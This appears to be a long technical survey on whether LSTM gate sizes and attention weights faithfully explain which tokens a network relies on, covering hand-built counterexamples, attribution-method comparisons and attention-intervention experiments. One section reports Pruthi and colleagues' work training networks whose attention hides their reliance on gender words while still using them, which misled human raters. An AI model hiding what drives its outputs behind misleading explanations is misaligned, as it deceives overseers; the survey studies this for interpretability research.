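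The counterexample becomes stronger if the strings can also contain a letter "c" that the network should ignore. The network could ignore "c" by giving it a candidate value of 0, with its input gate still at 1. Measuring importance by gate size would then rate "c" as highly as the letters that decide the answer.

The same task also has a solution with informative gates. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes a counter that sets the input gate to 0 and the forget gate to 1 whenever it reads a symbol that shouldn't affect the count. A network built this way would give the same answers as the one with open gates, but its input gates would distinguish "c" from the other letters.

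### A network that clears its memory at every token

Hao's second problem is to decide whether a string contains any of the pairs "ab", "bc", "cd" or "dc", in that order but not necessarily next to each other. For example, "acb" counts as true because "b" comes after "a".

One of the two networks for this problem imitates a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed number of states as it reads. The state records what the machine needs to know about the string so far. The LSTM has one memory entry for every combination of a state and a letter. At each token, three things happen:

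1. The forget gates close completely, so nothing in the old cell state survives.
2. The candidate is positive in every entry that belongs to the current letter.
3. The input gates open only in entries whose state can follow from the previous one, which the network reads from the hidden state.

Exactly one entry satisfies both the second and third conditions, and it holds the new state. The output gates are always open, so this entry is also the only one active in the hidden state.

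Since every later forget gate is 0, the accumulated weight of every token except the last is 0. In "acb", the unrolled sum therefore assigns the whole final memory to "b". But "a" is just as necessary, because changing it to "c" makes the answer "false". The string "aba" is a worse case, because the last letter receives all of the weight even though it can't affect the answer once "ab" is complete.

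The "a" acts through the hidden state, which determines which input gates open at the next token. The gates are essential here, but the information is in which ones open, and gate size doesn't show that. From the current state, each of the four letters can lead to exactly one next state, so exactly four input gates open at every token. The mean and L2 norm of the input gates are therefore the same at every position in every string.

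Hao's other network for this problem uses seven counters, and its input gate size does vary. Four counters record how often each letter has occurred, and their input gates are always open. The other three count letters that complete a pair. Each one's input gate opens once a suitable first letter has occurred, and then stays open.

| String "acb" | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open input gates, out of seven | 4 | 5 | 6 |
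| Mean input gate | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Answer without this token | false | true | false |

The irrelevant "c" has a larger mean gate than the "a" that the answer depends on. The weights from the current token to the input gates are all zero in this network, so the gates at a position don't depend on the letter there. The string "acc" has the same three gate sizes as "acb", although the answer for "acc" is "false". Gate size measures how many different letters came earlier.

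### Five scoring methods on Hao's networks

Hao tested leave-one-out (replacing a token's vector with zeros), saliency, derivative times input, relevance propagation and integrated gradients, a variant of derivative times input that averages the derivative over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one. Hao's fourth network reads two kinds of brackets and predicts which closing bracket should come next, so the important token is the most recent bracket still open.

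| Method | Counting | Pairs, with counters | Pairs, finite-state | Brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Correct signs, unequal sizes | Misses repeated letters | Marks some irrelevant letters | Inconsistent |
| Saliency | All zero | Favours later letters | Last letter only | All zero |
| Derivative times input | As expected | Misses repeated letters | Last letter only | All zero |
| Integrated gradients | As expected | Mostly right | No clear pattern | All zero |
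| Relevance propagation | Can miss early letters | Misses the first letter of a pair | Last letter only | Finds the bracket, also marks others |

All five methods produced a wrong heat map for at least one network, and none correctly explained the finite-state network. Hao concludes that readers should view such heat maps with scepticism.

In the finite-state network, earlier letters affect the answer only through input gates that are almost exactly 0 or 1. The sigmoid is nearly flat at those values, so its derivative is close to zero and gradient methods miss the letters. Relevance propagation also misses them, but because the version Hao used assigns no relevance to gates.

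In the counting network, relevance propagation fails on strings like "aabbb". After four letters the count is back at zero, so the old memory adds nothing to the final sum and the last "b" gets all the relevance. Hao checked this explanation by lowering the bias that holds the gates open, so that the count no longer returned exactly to zero. With gates at 0.999, the network still classified every test string correctly, but balanced beginnings got a score of zero in only 22% of strings, compared with 99.8% when a higher bias brought the gates even closer to 1.

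Some of these failures depend on how Hao applied the method. For saliency, Hao added up the signed derivatives for all the possible letters at a position. In the counting network, the derivatives for "a" and "b" are equal and opposite, so the total is always zero. Taking their norm instead, as Ghaeini and colleagues did for gates, would give every letter the same positive score, so the heat map would no longer be blank but would still not show the signs.

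Leave-one-out has a similar problem in the finite-state network. Replacing a letter with zeros makes the candidate zero, which empties the memory and returns the network to its state at the start of the string. Zeroing the "c" in "acb" therefore also erases the "a". Deleting the "c" to leave "ab" would have correctly left the answer unchanged.

People can also disagree about the right scores. In "aacb", leave-one-out gives both a's a score of zero in the network with counters, because removing either one leaves the other. Hao expects both to have positive scores, since each forms a pair with "b". Zero is still correct as a measure of whether removing that single letter would matter.

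A removal test avoids part of this dispute. Hao took 100 strings containing at least one of the pairs and repeatedly deleted the letter with the highest score until no pair was left. Every shorter string is still a valid input, so the test doesn't have the problem of ungrammatical sentences. The table shows the average share of each string that was deleted.

| Order of removal | Pairs, with counters (%) | Pairs, finite-state (%) |
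|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Derivative times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Saliency | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients does almost as well as possible on one network but hardly better than random on the other, although both networks give the same answers. Gate size would do no better than random on the finite-state network, because every letter would get the same score.

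Hao also varied how strongly the network with counters saturates. Three versions gave identical answers and their candidate values differed by less than 0.001, but their heat maps from integrated gradients looked different. So a heat map can change with details of the weights that hardly affect what the network computes.

### Subtraction with a one-unit LSTM

Hand-built networks don't show whether the same failures occur after training. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, which also includes the film-review removal test, Arras and colleagues tested trained LSTMs on arithmetic. Each sequence contains two numbers to add or subtract, placed at random positions among distracting numbers. The input at each position is a pair of values, with the relevant numbers in the first value and the distractors in the second so that the network can tell them apart.

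For each task, Arras and colleagues trained 50 LSTMs with a single hidden unit on sequences of 4 to 10 steps and tested them on sequences of 13 or 14. The mean squared error was below 0.0001, so answers were typically off by roughly 0.01 or less. This largely rules out shortcuts, because the numbers are random and a network this accurate must use both of them and can't rely much on the distractors.

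Four methods were almost perfect on addition: derivative times input, leave-one-out, contextual decomposition, and relevance propagation that assigns all the relevance to the content. Their results differed on subtraction, where a good score should rise with the first number (a correlation of 1), fall with the second (a correlation of -1), and be zero for the distractors.

| Method, on subtraction | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of total score on the two numbers (%) |
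|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, all to the content | 0.99 | -0.99 | 99 |
| Derivative times input | 0.98 | -0.99 | 98 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.99 | -0.69 | 25 |
| Contextual decomposition | -0.26 | -0.50 | 49 |
| Relevance, half to the gate | 0.08 | -0.29 | 42 |

Leave-one-out assigned three quarters of its total score to the distractors. Arras and colleagues suggest that this happened because the network was trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers, so blanking one disrupted its computation. They also explain that subtraction is harder than addition because order matters, so the network must use its gates to keep track of which number came first.

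They regard the task as a minimum requirement for trusting a method on text. That may be too strict, since contextual decomposition did well in their removal test on film reviews. Failing at subtraction is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a method will fail on every LSTM.

Arras and colleagues don't report the gate activations of these networks. The addition task has a solution much like Hao's counter, in which the gates are always open and the candidate value is zero for distractors. It would be useful to know how many of the 50 trained networks learned this solution.

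### Known answers in real text

The tests described earlier from Poerner and colleagues, which used verbs and joined documents, are a compromise between toy tasks and ordinary text. The networks learn from real language, but the researchers still know roughly where the relevant words should be.

The important tokens are known only roughly. A positive restaurant review can contain a negative sentence, and nearly always contains neutral ones. In "few if any events in history are", the network can predict a plural verb from "few", although only the noun "events" counts as correct in the test. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, but they consider comparisons between methods valid.

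Even so, how the methods compare depends on the task. One of their methods, based on LIME, runs the network on random phrases of up to six words and estimates each word's effect from the results. For the LSTM that predicts topics, this method found a word from the right post 83% of the time, more often than any other method. For the LSTM that predicts verbs, it found the subject only 67% of the time, barely better than always choosing the word just before the verb. The method can't detect dependencies that span more than six words.

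The norm of the derivative did badly in a further test with joined sentences from Yelp reviews. The word it ranked highest came from a review with the predicted sentiment 67% of the time, compared with 70% for a word picked at random. The figure was 91% for relevance propagation and 92% for cell decomposition.

Poerner and colleagues also examined cases where the LSTM predicted the wrong form of the verb. The network presumably relied on something other than the subject in these cases, so they checked instead whether the highest-scoring word was a noun whose number matched the wrong prediction, such as "cars" when the network wrongly chose a plural verb. It was such a noun 57% of the time with cell decomposition and 52% with relevance propagation, compared with 12% for a random word. This test improves on checking against the subject, but it still assumes that a noun caused the error.

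### Why saliency fades for early inputs

In Ismail and colleagues' experiments with noise, the important inputs were known to be the block of time steps containing the signal. In their clearest case, an LSTM was 98.6% accurate but had almost no saliency at a signal in the middle of the sequence. When the signal was in the first 30 steps, the ordinary LSTM was only 53.4% accurate with two classes, so it had barely learned the task and there may have been nothing for saliency to detect.

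Ismail and colleagues trace the fading to the forget gate. They differentiate each hidden state with respect to the previous one and drop the terms that pass through the recurrent weight matrices, which shrink towards zero over many steps if those weights are small enough. This leaves

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} \approx o_t \odot (1 - \tanh^2 c_t) \odot f_t$$

The cell state passes directly to the next cell state without going through the output gate or the tanh, so those two factors should apply only once, at the end. With an output gate of 0.8, a tanh slope of 0.9 and a forget gate of 0.95, the derivative along this direct path after 20 steps is 0.95^20 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.26. The approximation overstates the fading because it applies all three factors at every step, which multiplies the derivative by 0.684 each time and leaves only 0.0005. The conclusion that the forget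 gate controls the fading still holds, and the experiments don't depend on the approximation.

Their remedy, *input-cell attention*, changes the network. At each step, the LSTM receives a set of weighted averages of all the inputs so far, instead of the current input alone. A small network computes the weights:

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Here $X_t$ contains the inputs up to step $t$, each row of $A_t$ is one set of weights, and $M_t$ is what the LSTM receives. Every input now has a short path to the last step. The overlap between saliency and the signal rose from 0.000 to 0.124 when the signal was in the middle, and from 0.019 to 0.110 when it was at the end. Pooling the hidden states of an ordinary LSTM helped less. When the signal was in the middle, mean pooling gave an overlap of 0.038 and max pooling gave 0.001.

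The team also used brain scans of people performing different tasks and then resting. Networks trained on the rest period alone could only guess which task a person had done. But more than 70% of the features that saliency ranked in the top tenth for the ordinary LSTM came from that period. Removing those top-tenth features lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 2%, while removing the features that saliency ranked highest for the network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6%. The ordinary LSTM evidently relied on features that its saliency map missed.

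Input-cell attention makes saliency more informative but the gates harder to interpret. Each input gate scales content computed from a mixture of many inputs, so a large gate value can't be attributed to any one of them. Because the method also changes the network, it doesn't show what an existing LSTM relied on.

### How closely hand-built networks resemble trained ones

LSTMs can learn to count through training. Weiss and colleagues trained one with ten memory entries to recognise strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, with up to 100 of each. The trained network recognised strings with up to 256 of each letter, and a plot of its memory shows an entry rising with each "a" and falling with each "b". A GRU trained on the same strings was less accurate and had no clear counter.

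The learned counter is imprecise because its gates are not fully open or closed. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a counter that goes up by 0.99 for each a and down by 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's and 100 b's, it would be off by 1.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) compares a hand-built LSTM for this problem with trained LSTMs of the same size. The best network from 3,360 training configurations was correct on strings with up to 72 of each letter, then began to accept strings with one "b" too few. Its memory contained an imperfect counter and two entries whose purpose Lan and colleagues couldn't determine.

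Gate sizes are also uninformative in their hand-built network. Its input and forget gates are always open, and exactly one of its three output gates is open at each token, so the input, forget and output gate sizes are all constant. Lan and colleagues found that common training objectives don't favour this solution. The network uses weights of 127 and more to hold the gates open, and a standard penalty on large weights raises its training loss to about 37,200, compared with 42 for the best trained network.

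The counterexample also works with less extreme weights. Hao's counting network was still 96% accurate on a difficult test set with a gate bias of 5, and fully accurate with a bias of 7. Each gate still had the same value for every token. *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024) reports that the hidden state of LSTMs trained on the same counting problem quickly approaches its limits, which makes the gates more stable. This is some evidence that trained counting networks also have nearly constant gates, at least during a long run of one letter.

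The finite-state network is less realistic. Its forget gates are always closed, so it erases everything at each token. Karpathy and colleagues found no such gates in their trained LSTMs, so a network trained on text is unlikely to behave this way. But the counterexample depends on an early token changing later gates, and this does occur in trained networks, including the language model that Lakretz and colleagues studied.

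Hao's networks thus disprove the general claim that gate size shows which tokens an LSTM relies on. They don't show how often the claim fails in networks trained on text, where the current word normally does affect the input gate.

### When gates and another method disagree

Zhang and colleagues note that when several methods give different heat maps for one network, it is unclear which to trust. Hao's networks show why a disagreement with gate size isn't enough to decide which one to trust.

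For "aabbb" in the counting network, relevance propagation assigns all the relevance to the last "b", while the gates are equal at all five letters. Each letter changes the count by the same amount, so the gates are closer to the correct answer, but only because they are equal for every string. For "acb" in the network with counters, integrated gradients correctly picks out "a" and "b", while gate size wrongly ranks "c" above "a". In the finite-state network, relevance propagation wrongly marks only the last letter, and gate size wrongly marks all three equally.

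Different methods can also agree on the wrong token. In the finite-state network, saliency, derivative times input, relevance propagation and accumulated weights all select the last letter, even for "aba", where that letter is irrelevant. They agree because none of them detects influence that passes through a saturated gate. Running the network on "ab" would expose the error, since the answer is the same as for "aba".

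## Experiments that change or replace attention weights

Besides changing the input string, researchers have tested attention as an explanation by changing the attention weights and checking whether the prediction changes. Many of these studies used LSTMs or GRUs. In these networks, a classifier uses an attention-weighted average of the hidden states, much as in gate-weighted pooling. The experiments are therefore directly relevant to gates used for pooling, but only indirectly relevant to gates that control an LSTM's memory.

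### Attention compared with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace trained bidirectional LSTMs with attention on seven text classification tasks, on question answering and on SNLI. For each test text, they compared the ranking of words by attention weight with rankings from gradients and from leave-one-out. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70% of pairs.

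For contrast, they also trained networks without recurrence, in which each hidden state depends on a single word. The table gives the average correlation with attention, or a range of averages when they differ between labels.

| Task | LSTM, gradients | LSTM, leave-one-out | No recurrence, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film review sentences | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
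| Baseball or hockey newsgroup | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital discharge notes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

Attention agrees only weakly with the other rankings in the LSTMs, but much better in the networks without recurrence. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because an LSTM's hidden state at one word can contain information about any other word, while a heat map shows the weight as if it belonged to that word alone.

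Some of the disagreement could be noise, since most words in a long document hardly matter and their order in any ranking is close to random. But this noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two generally agreed with each other better than with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. The one exception was SNLI, where leave-one-out agreed no better with gradients than with attention.

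Jain and Wallace acknowledge that there is no objective threshold for how strong the correlation should be. Even their main critics, Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019), find the correlation experiment convincing, but they object to the experiments that change the weights.

### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace computed the hidden states for a text once, then shuffled the attention weights among its words 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. For many texts the change was small, even when one word had a large weight. The clearest exception was notes that the network had classified as describing diabetes. A few words in these notes are probably strong evidence for the label, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction a lot.

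They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the network's own while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights with a divergence close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the network's own attention was highest at "waste". With alternative weights that were highest at "was", the network still gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive.

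Simple arithmetic makes such substitutes easy to find. Suppose a text has four words, and the classifier's readout weights turn their hidden states into scores of 3, 1, 2 and 2. Attention weights of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) give an average of 2, and so do weights of (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), although the two sets share no words. (Substitution is even easier if the hidden states are similar.)

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a search for substitute attention weights will nearly always succeed on film reviews. Reviews in the IMDB data average 179 tokens, so the search can adjust about 179 weights, while a binary classifier reduces all the hidden states to one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched separately for each text, so the search never produced a network whose attention layer would itself attend to "was". Jain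 and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substitutes.

The objection is right that the search shows only that the classifier would give about the same prediction with other weights, and doesn't show that training might have produced those weights. The experiment also changes only the attention weights and leaves the review's words in place. Removing "waste" would change the other hidden states, including the one at "was", so the prediction might depend heavily on "waste" even if the weight on it makes no difference.

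### Uniform weights and random seeds

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that a network's attention weights can't be expected to explain much if the network does equally well when it gives every word the same weight. They retrained Jain and Wallace's networks with uniform weights, which is the same as mean pooling, and compared F1 scores.

| Task | Learned attention | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
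| Chronic or acute anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Film review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| World or business news | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Baseball or hockey newsgroup | 0.942 | 0.934 |

They concluded that the news and newsgroup tasks are poor tests of attention and dropped both. The newsgroup task had some of Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations. But, as with Li and colleagues' embedding dimensions, a network that learned with attention may still rely on its attention weights even if a retrained one can do without them.

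Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network with eight random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary with the seed alone. The weights were surprisingly similar on film review sentences. They varied widely on notes about patients without diabetes, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes are less remarkable.

This variation also makes attention heat maps hard to interpret. If a new seed moves the weights to different words, either the networks rely on different words or the weights don't indicate what they rely on. Comparing the weights alone can't show which explanation is correct.

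### Training a network to use different weights

To answer their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate an ordinary network's predictions while attending to different words. The training loss for each text is

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures how far the new network's prediction $\hat{y}_a$ is from the ordinary network's prediction $\hat{y}_b$. The second rewards a difference between the two networks' attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. Unlike the earlier search, this method has to produce one attention layer that works for every text.

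They also tested whether attention weights are useful to a simpler model. This model processes each word without access to its neighbours and averages the results using weights taken from another network. The table shows F1 scores with $\lambda$ at 0.001.

| Task | Adversarial LSTM | Divergence from ordinary attention | Simple model, uniform weights | Simple model, ordinary LSTM's weights | Simple model, adversarial LSTM's weights |
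|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film review sentences | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

On IMDB, the adversarial network performs as well as the ordinary one (0.902) with attention weights that are almost as different as possible. On diabetes, performance falls from 0.775 to 0.690, below the score with uniform weights, so attention there is harder to replace. A smaller $\lambda$ keeps the diabetes score at 0.775, but the divergence is then only 0.409.

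On all four tasks, the simple model does better with an ordinary LSTM's attention weights than with uniform weights or weights it learns itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention weights contain information about which words matter. The simple model does much worse with the adversarial weights, except on the anemia task.

This is good evidence that ordinary attention tends to pick out informative words. It doesn't establish that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words, because the test measures how useful the weights are to a different model. On IMDB, the adversarial LSTM scores 0.905 and the simple model scores 0.700 with the same weights, presumably because the LSTM's hidden states at uninformative words contain information from elsewhere in the review.

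The method may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried it on question answering and natural language inference, but could not get it to produce different attention weights. This limits how far the classification results apply to inference, the task used in most of the work on gate size.

### Setting attention weights to zero

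In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used a gentler intervention. They set selected attention weights to zero, rescaled the others proportionally to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted label changed. They rescaled because the weighted average would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during the classifier's training.

They used ratings of films, products and businesses, and the task of sorting questions into ten topics. Some of their networks apply attention to every word in the document, while others build a vector for each sentence and apply attention to those vectors. In both cases they tested only the last attention layer.

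Serrano and Smith found that removing the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the highest weight was 0.4 larger. In the recurrent networks with attention over sentences, 84% to 90% of documents kept their label when either weight was removed. They point out that several sentences may each be enough to identify a topic, which would explain some of this.

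Rescaling also affects what the test measures. Suppose a label's score is the weighted average of the three values in the second row below.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Score of the hidden state alone | 2 | 3 | -1 |
| Weight times score | 1.2 | 0.9 | -0.1 |
| Total score after removing this weight | 2.00 | 1.57 | 2.33 |

With rescaling, removing token 1 leaves the total at 2.0, because this token supports the label exactly as strongly as the average. Without rescaling, the total would fall to 0.8. A small effect in Serrano and Smith's test can therefore mean that the remaining tokens can substitute for the removed one, even if it supplied most of the score.

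Serrano and Smith next removed attention weights one after another until the model's predicted label changed. They compared four orders: by attention weight, by the derivative of that label's probability with respect to each weight, by weight times derivative, and at random. The first three correspond closely to gate size, gate saliency and gate times derivative.

Removal in order of attention weight usually changed the label sooner than random removal, but later than removal in order of the derivative. In every network with an encoder (recurrent, or convolutional and limited to nearby words), the documents on which the derivative ordering changed the label sooner outnumbered those on which the attention ordering did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ordering by the derivative multiplied by the attention weight often changed the label slightly sooner still.

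Derivatives have an advantage in this test because their sign shows whether a hidden state counts for or against the predicted label. Attention weights have no sign, so a hidden state that counts against the label can have a large weight even though removing it won't change the label. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better under a definition of importance that includes evidence for any label. Gate size has the same disadvantage as attention because it also has no sign.

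In several networks, the typical document kept its label until nearly all the attention weights had been removed. Labels changed much sooner in word-level networks whose hidden states combined only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still in networks with no encoder. In the networks with no encoder, attention weights did about as well as derivatives or better. The recurrent encoder therefore seems to spread the evidence over many hidden states, which makes any single weight less informative about the words.

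*CVTA* (2026) used the same kind of intervention on a network that predicts irregular time series. Removing the three most attended variables clearly increased the prediction error, which the paper presents as evidence that the network's attention is faithful. Serrano and Smith had also found that the highest weights usually matter more than others, so a comparison with derivatives would be a harder test. Measuring the change in the prediction instead of the error would help distinguish the variables the network used from those that were useful for predicting accurately.

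### Networks trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, point out that nobody would be misled by weights that the network never produces. They therefore trained networks whose real attention weights are misleading. They chose a set of words $I$ for each task, which they call impermissible, and added a penalty for attending to those words:

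$$-\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, the penalty is 0.69 when half the attention is on these words and 0.01 when 1% is. The network can still use the words in other ways without being penalized.

The table shows results, in percent, for a bidirectional LSTM. The first column of figures comes from networks trained on texts without the impermissible words, and the last two from networks trained with the penalty at $\lambda = 1$.

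| Task and impermissible words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary attention on the words | Accuracy with penalty | Attention with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon, gender words | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.7 | under 0.01 |
| Gender of a biography's subject, gender words | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.000001 |
| Review sentiment with an added Wikipedia sentence, the review | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 61.0 | 0.07 |
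| Admission to graduate school, rank and percentile | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 74.2 | under 0.01 |

The result is clearest in the second task, where the network classifies every biography correctly, which it could not do without the gender words, but assigns almost no attention to them. The physician-or-surgeon network also still benefits from gender words, though its attention weights don't show that it uses them.

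The other two rows are less clear. For sentiment, penalising attention to the review lowers accuracy by 16 points, but the network still does better than guessing, so it must be using the review. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the network is too small to keep attention off the review and still classify accurately, since BERT kept its accuracy above 90%. For reference letters, the penalised LSTM is no more accurate than one that never saw the rank and percentile, so it may have stopped using them.

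To find out how people would interpret such weights, Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 predictions from each of three networks that classified people as physicians or surgeons, with words highlighted by attention. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary network's predictions but none of the penalised network's. They rated the penalised network's highlighting almost as trustworthy as the ordinary network's (2.67 versus 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Highlighting from a network trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored only 1.00, because it usually concentrated on a single uninformative word. The sample was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

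Pruthi and colleagues also examined how the networks use the gender words while giving them little attention. When they set the remaining attention on these words to zero in the LSTM that identifies gender, it still classified over 99% of biographies correctly, because the recurrent connections had already copied the information to neighbouring hidden states. A network that applies attention directly to word embeddings can't copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead learned larger embeddings for the gender words, which made up for their small attention weights. In an LSTM, larger candidate values can make up for small input gates in the same way.

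The results extend to networks that generate text. In a GRU that translates English into German, the penalty cut attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1%. The BLEU score fell from 24.4 to 20.6, but was still above the 18.5 reached with uniform weights. On simpler tasks such as reversing a sequence, networks that differed only in their random seed responded to the penalty differently. Some shifted their attention by one or two positions, while others put all of it on the first hidden state.

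These results show that a recurrent network can use a word even when its attention weight is low. They are not evidence that this happens in ordinary networks, because ordinary training has no such penalty.

### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Jain and Wallace assume that if two sets of attention weights give the same prediction, neither explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation", so a second set of weights doesn't make the first a false explanation.

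Whether this works depends on what the explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, several explanations can be acceptable, and we judge them by asking people. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) aims for plausibility in bidirectional LSTMs and compares their attention with words that people have marked. But Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights for the same prediction are a problem if an explanation has to show how inputs lead to outputs.

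A set of weights can be one of several explanations only if it correctly describes something the prediction depended on. In the earlier example of "a dull, tedious film", highlighting one of the two adjectives gives an incomplete but true explanation. Highlighting "was" gives a true one only if removing or changing "was" affects the prediction. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) repeats the argument that explanations need not be exclusive, but also checks how a legal model's predictions change without the sentences that have the highest attention.

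Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. They argue that most of these papers aim to tell a developer which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that gradients, relevance propagation and removal tests were designed for that goal. These methods generally cover the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle. Using attention takes a little less computation, but a gradient needs only one line of code and one backward pass. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to validate attention by comparing it with gradients when the gradients are already available.

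The same argument applies to gate size, since anyone who can read an LSTM's gates can also compute its gradients.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the alternatives have limits, since removal tests can give a model unfamiliar inputs and a list of word scores leaves out how words interact. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations differently, so the choice of test matters too. Bastings and Filippova also think it is worth studying what attention does inside a network, even if it is a poor way to rank words. The equivalent for gates would be work like that of Lakretz and colleagues, who used gates to explain how particular units store a subject's number.

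The debate has continued with transformers. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention are wrong and that the effective part of the attention weights has a causal role in predictions. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side.

### Learning which attention weights predict the effect of removal

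In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use removal experiments to learn which of a transformer's attention heads have weights that predict the effect of removing text, rather than assuming that attention weights measure importance. They call this method AT2.

The score for a piece of text $s$ is a weighted sum over layers $\ell$ and heads $h$:

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h} \, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

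Here $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that a head gives to $s$ while the model generates its answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is a learned coefficient for that head. They learn the coefficients from 2,000 examples, with 32 random removals in each that hide every piece of text with probability one half. They adjust the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the scores of the remaining text and the probability of the original answer. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

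They tested AT2 on instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, scoring the parts of a document that the model used in its answer. They also tested it on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, scoring the model's own intermediate reasoning. AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removing text better than a plain average over heads, which did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. It did about as well as a method that runs many removals for each answer. Coefficients learned from a general dataset worked about as well as those learned on the task itself.

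AT2 also outperformed gradients, but the comparison used the size of the gradient without its sign, a kind of score that did badly in the LSTM tests too. AT2 had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of removal that the test measures.

One example shows why the heads need different coefficients. Given a report of a game, Phi-3.5-mini correctly answered a question about the length of a kicker's shortest field goal. One head attended strongly to the three distances the kicker had scored from, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. An average over heads mixes these patterns, much as mean gate size mixes memory entries that do different jobs.

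Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that their scores ignore interactions between pieces of text. Attention also contributes to the probabilities of every possible next word, not just the one the model produces. If "cat" and "dog" are both likely, the model may attend to evidence for both. The method is still accurate enough to be useful, since removing the lowest-scoring passages improved the models' answers to questions that require information from two documents.

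Their success supports a more limited claim than the one Jain and Wallace disputed. Attention weights can contain enough information to predict what a model relies on, but researchers need removal experiments to learn how to extract it.

Directly increasing attention has been less successful. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every layer of four small language models. At the strongest setting, this raised attention to those tokens by 16% to 24% where they measured it. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and seemed to get worse in the larger Llama model. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

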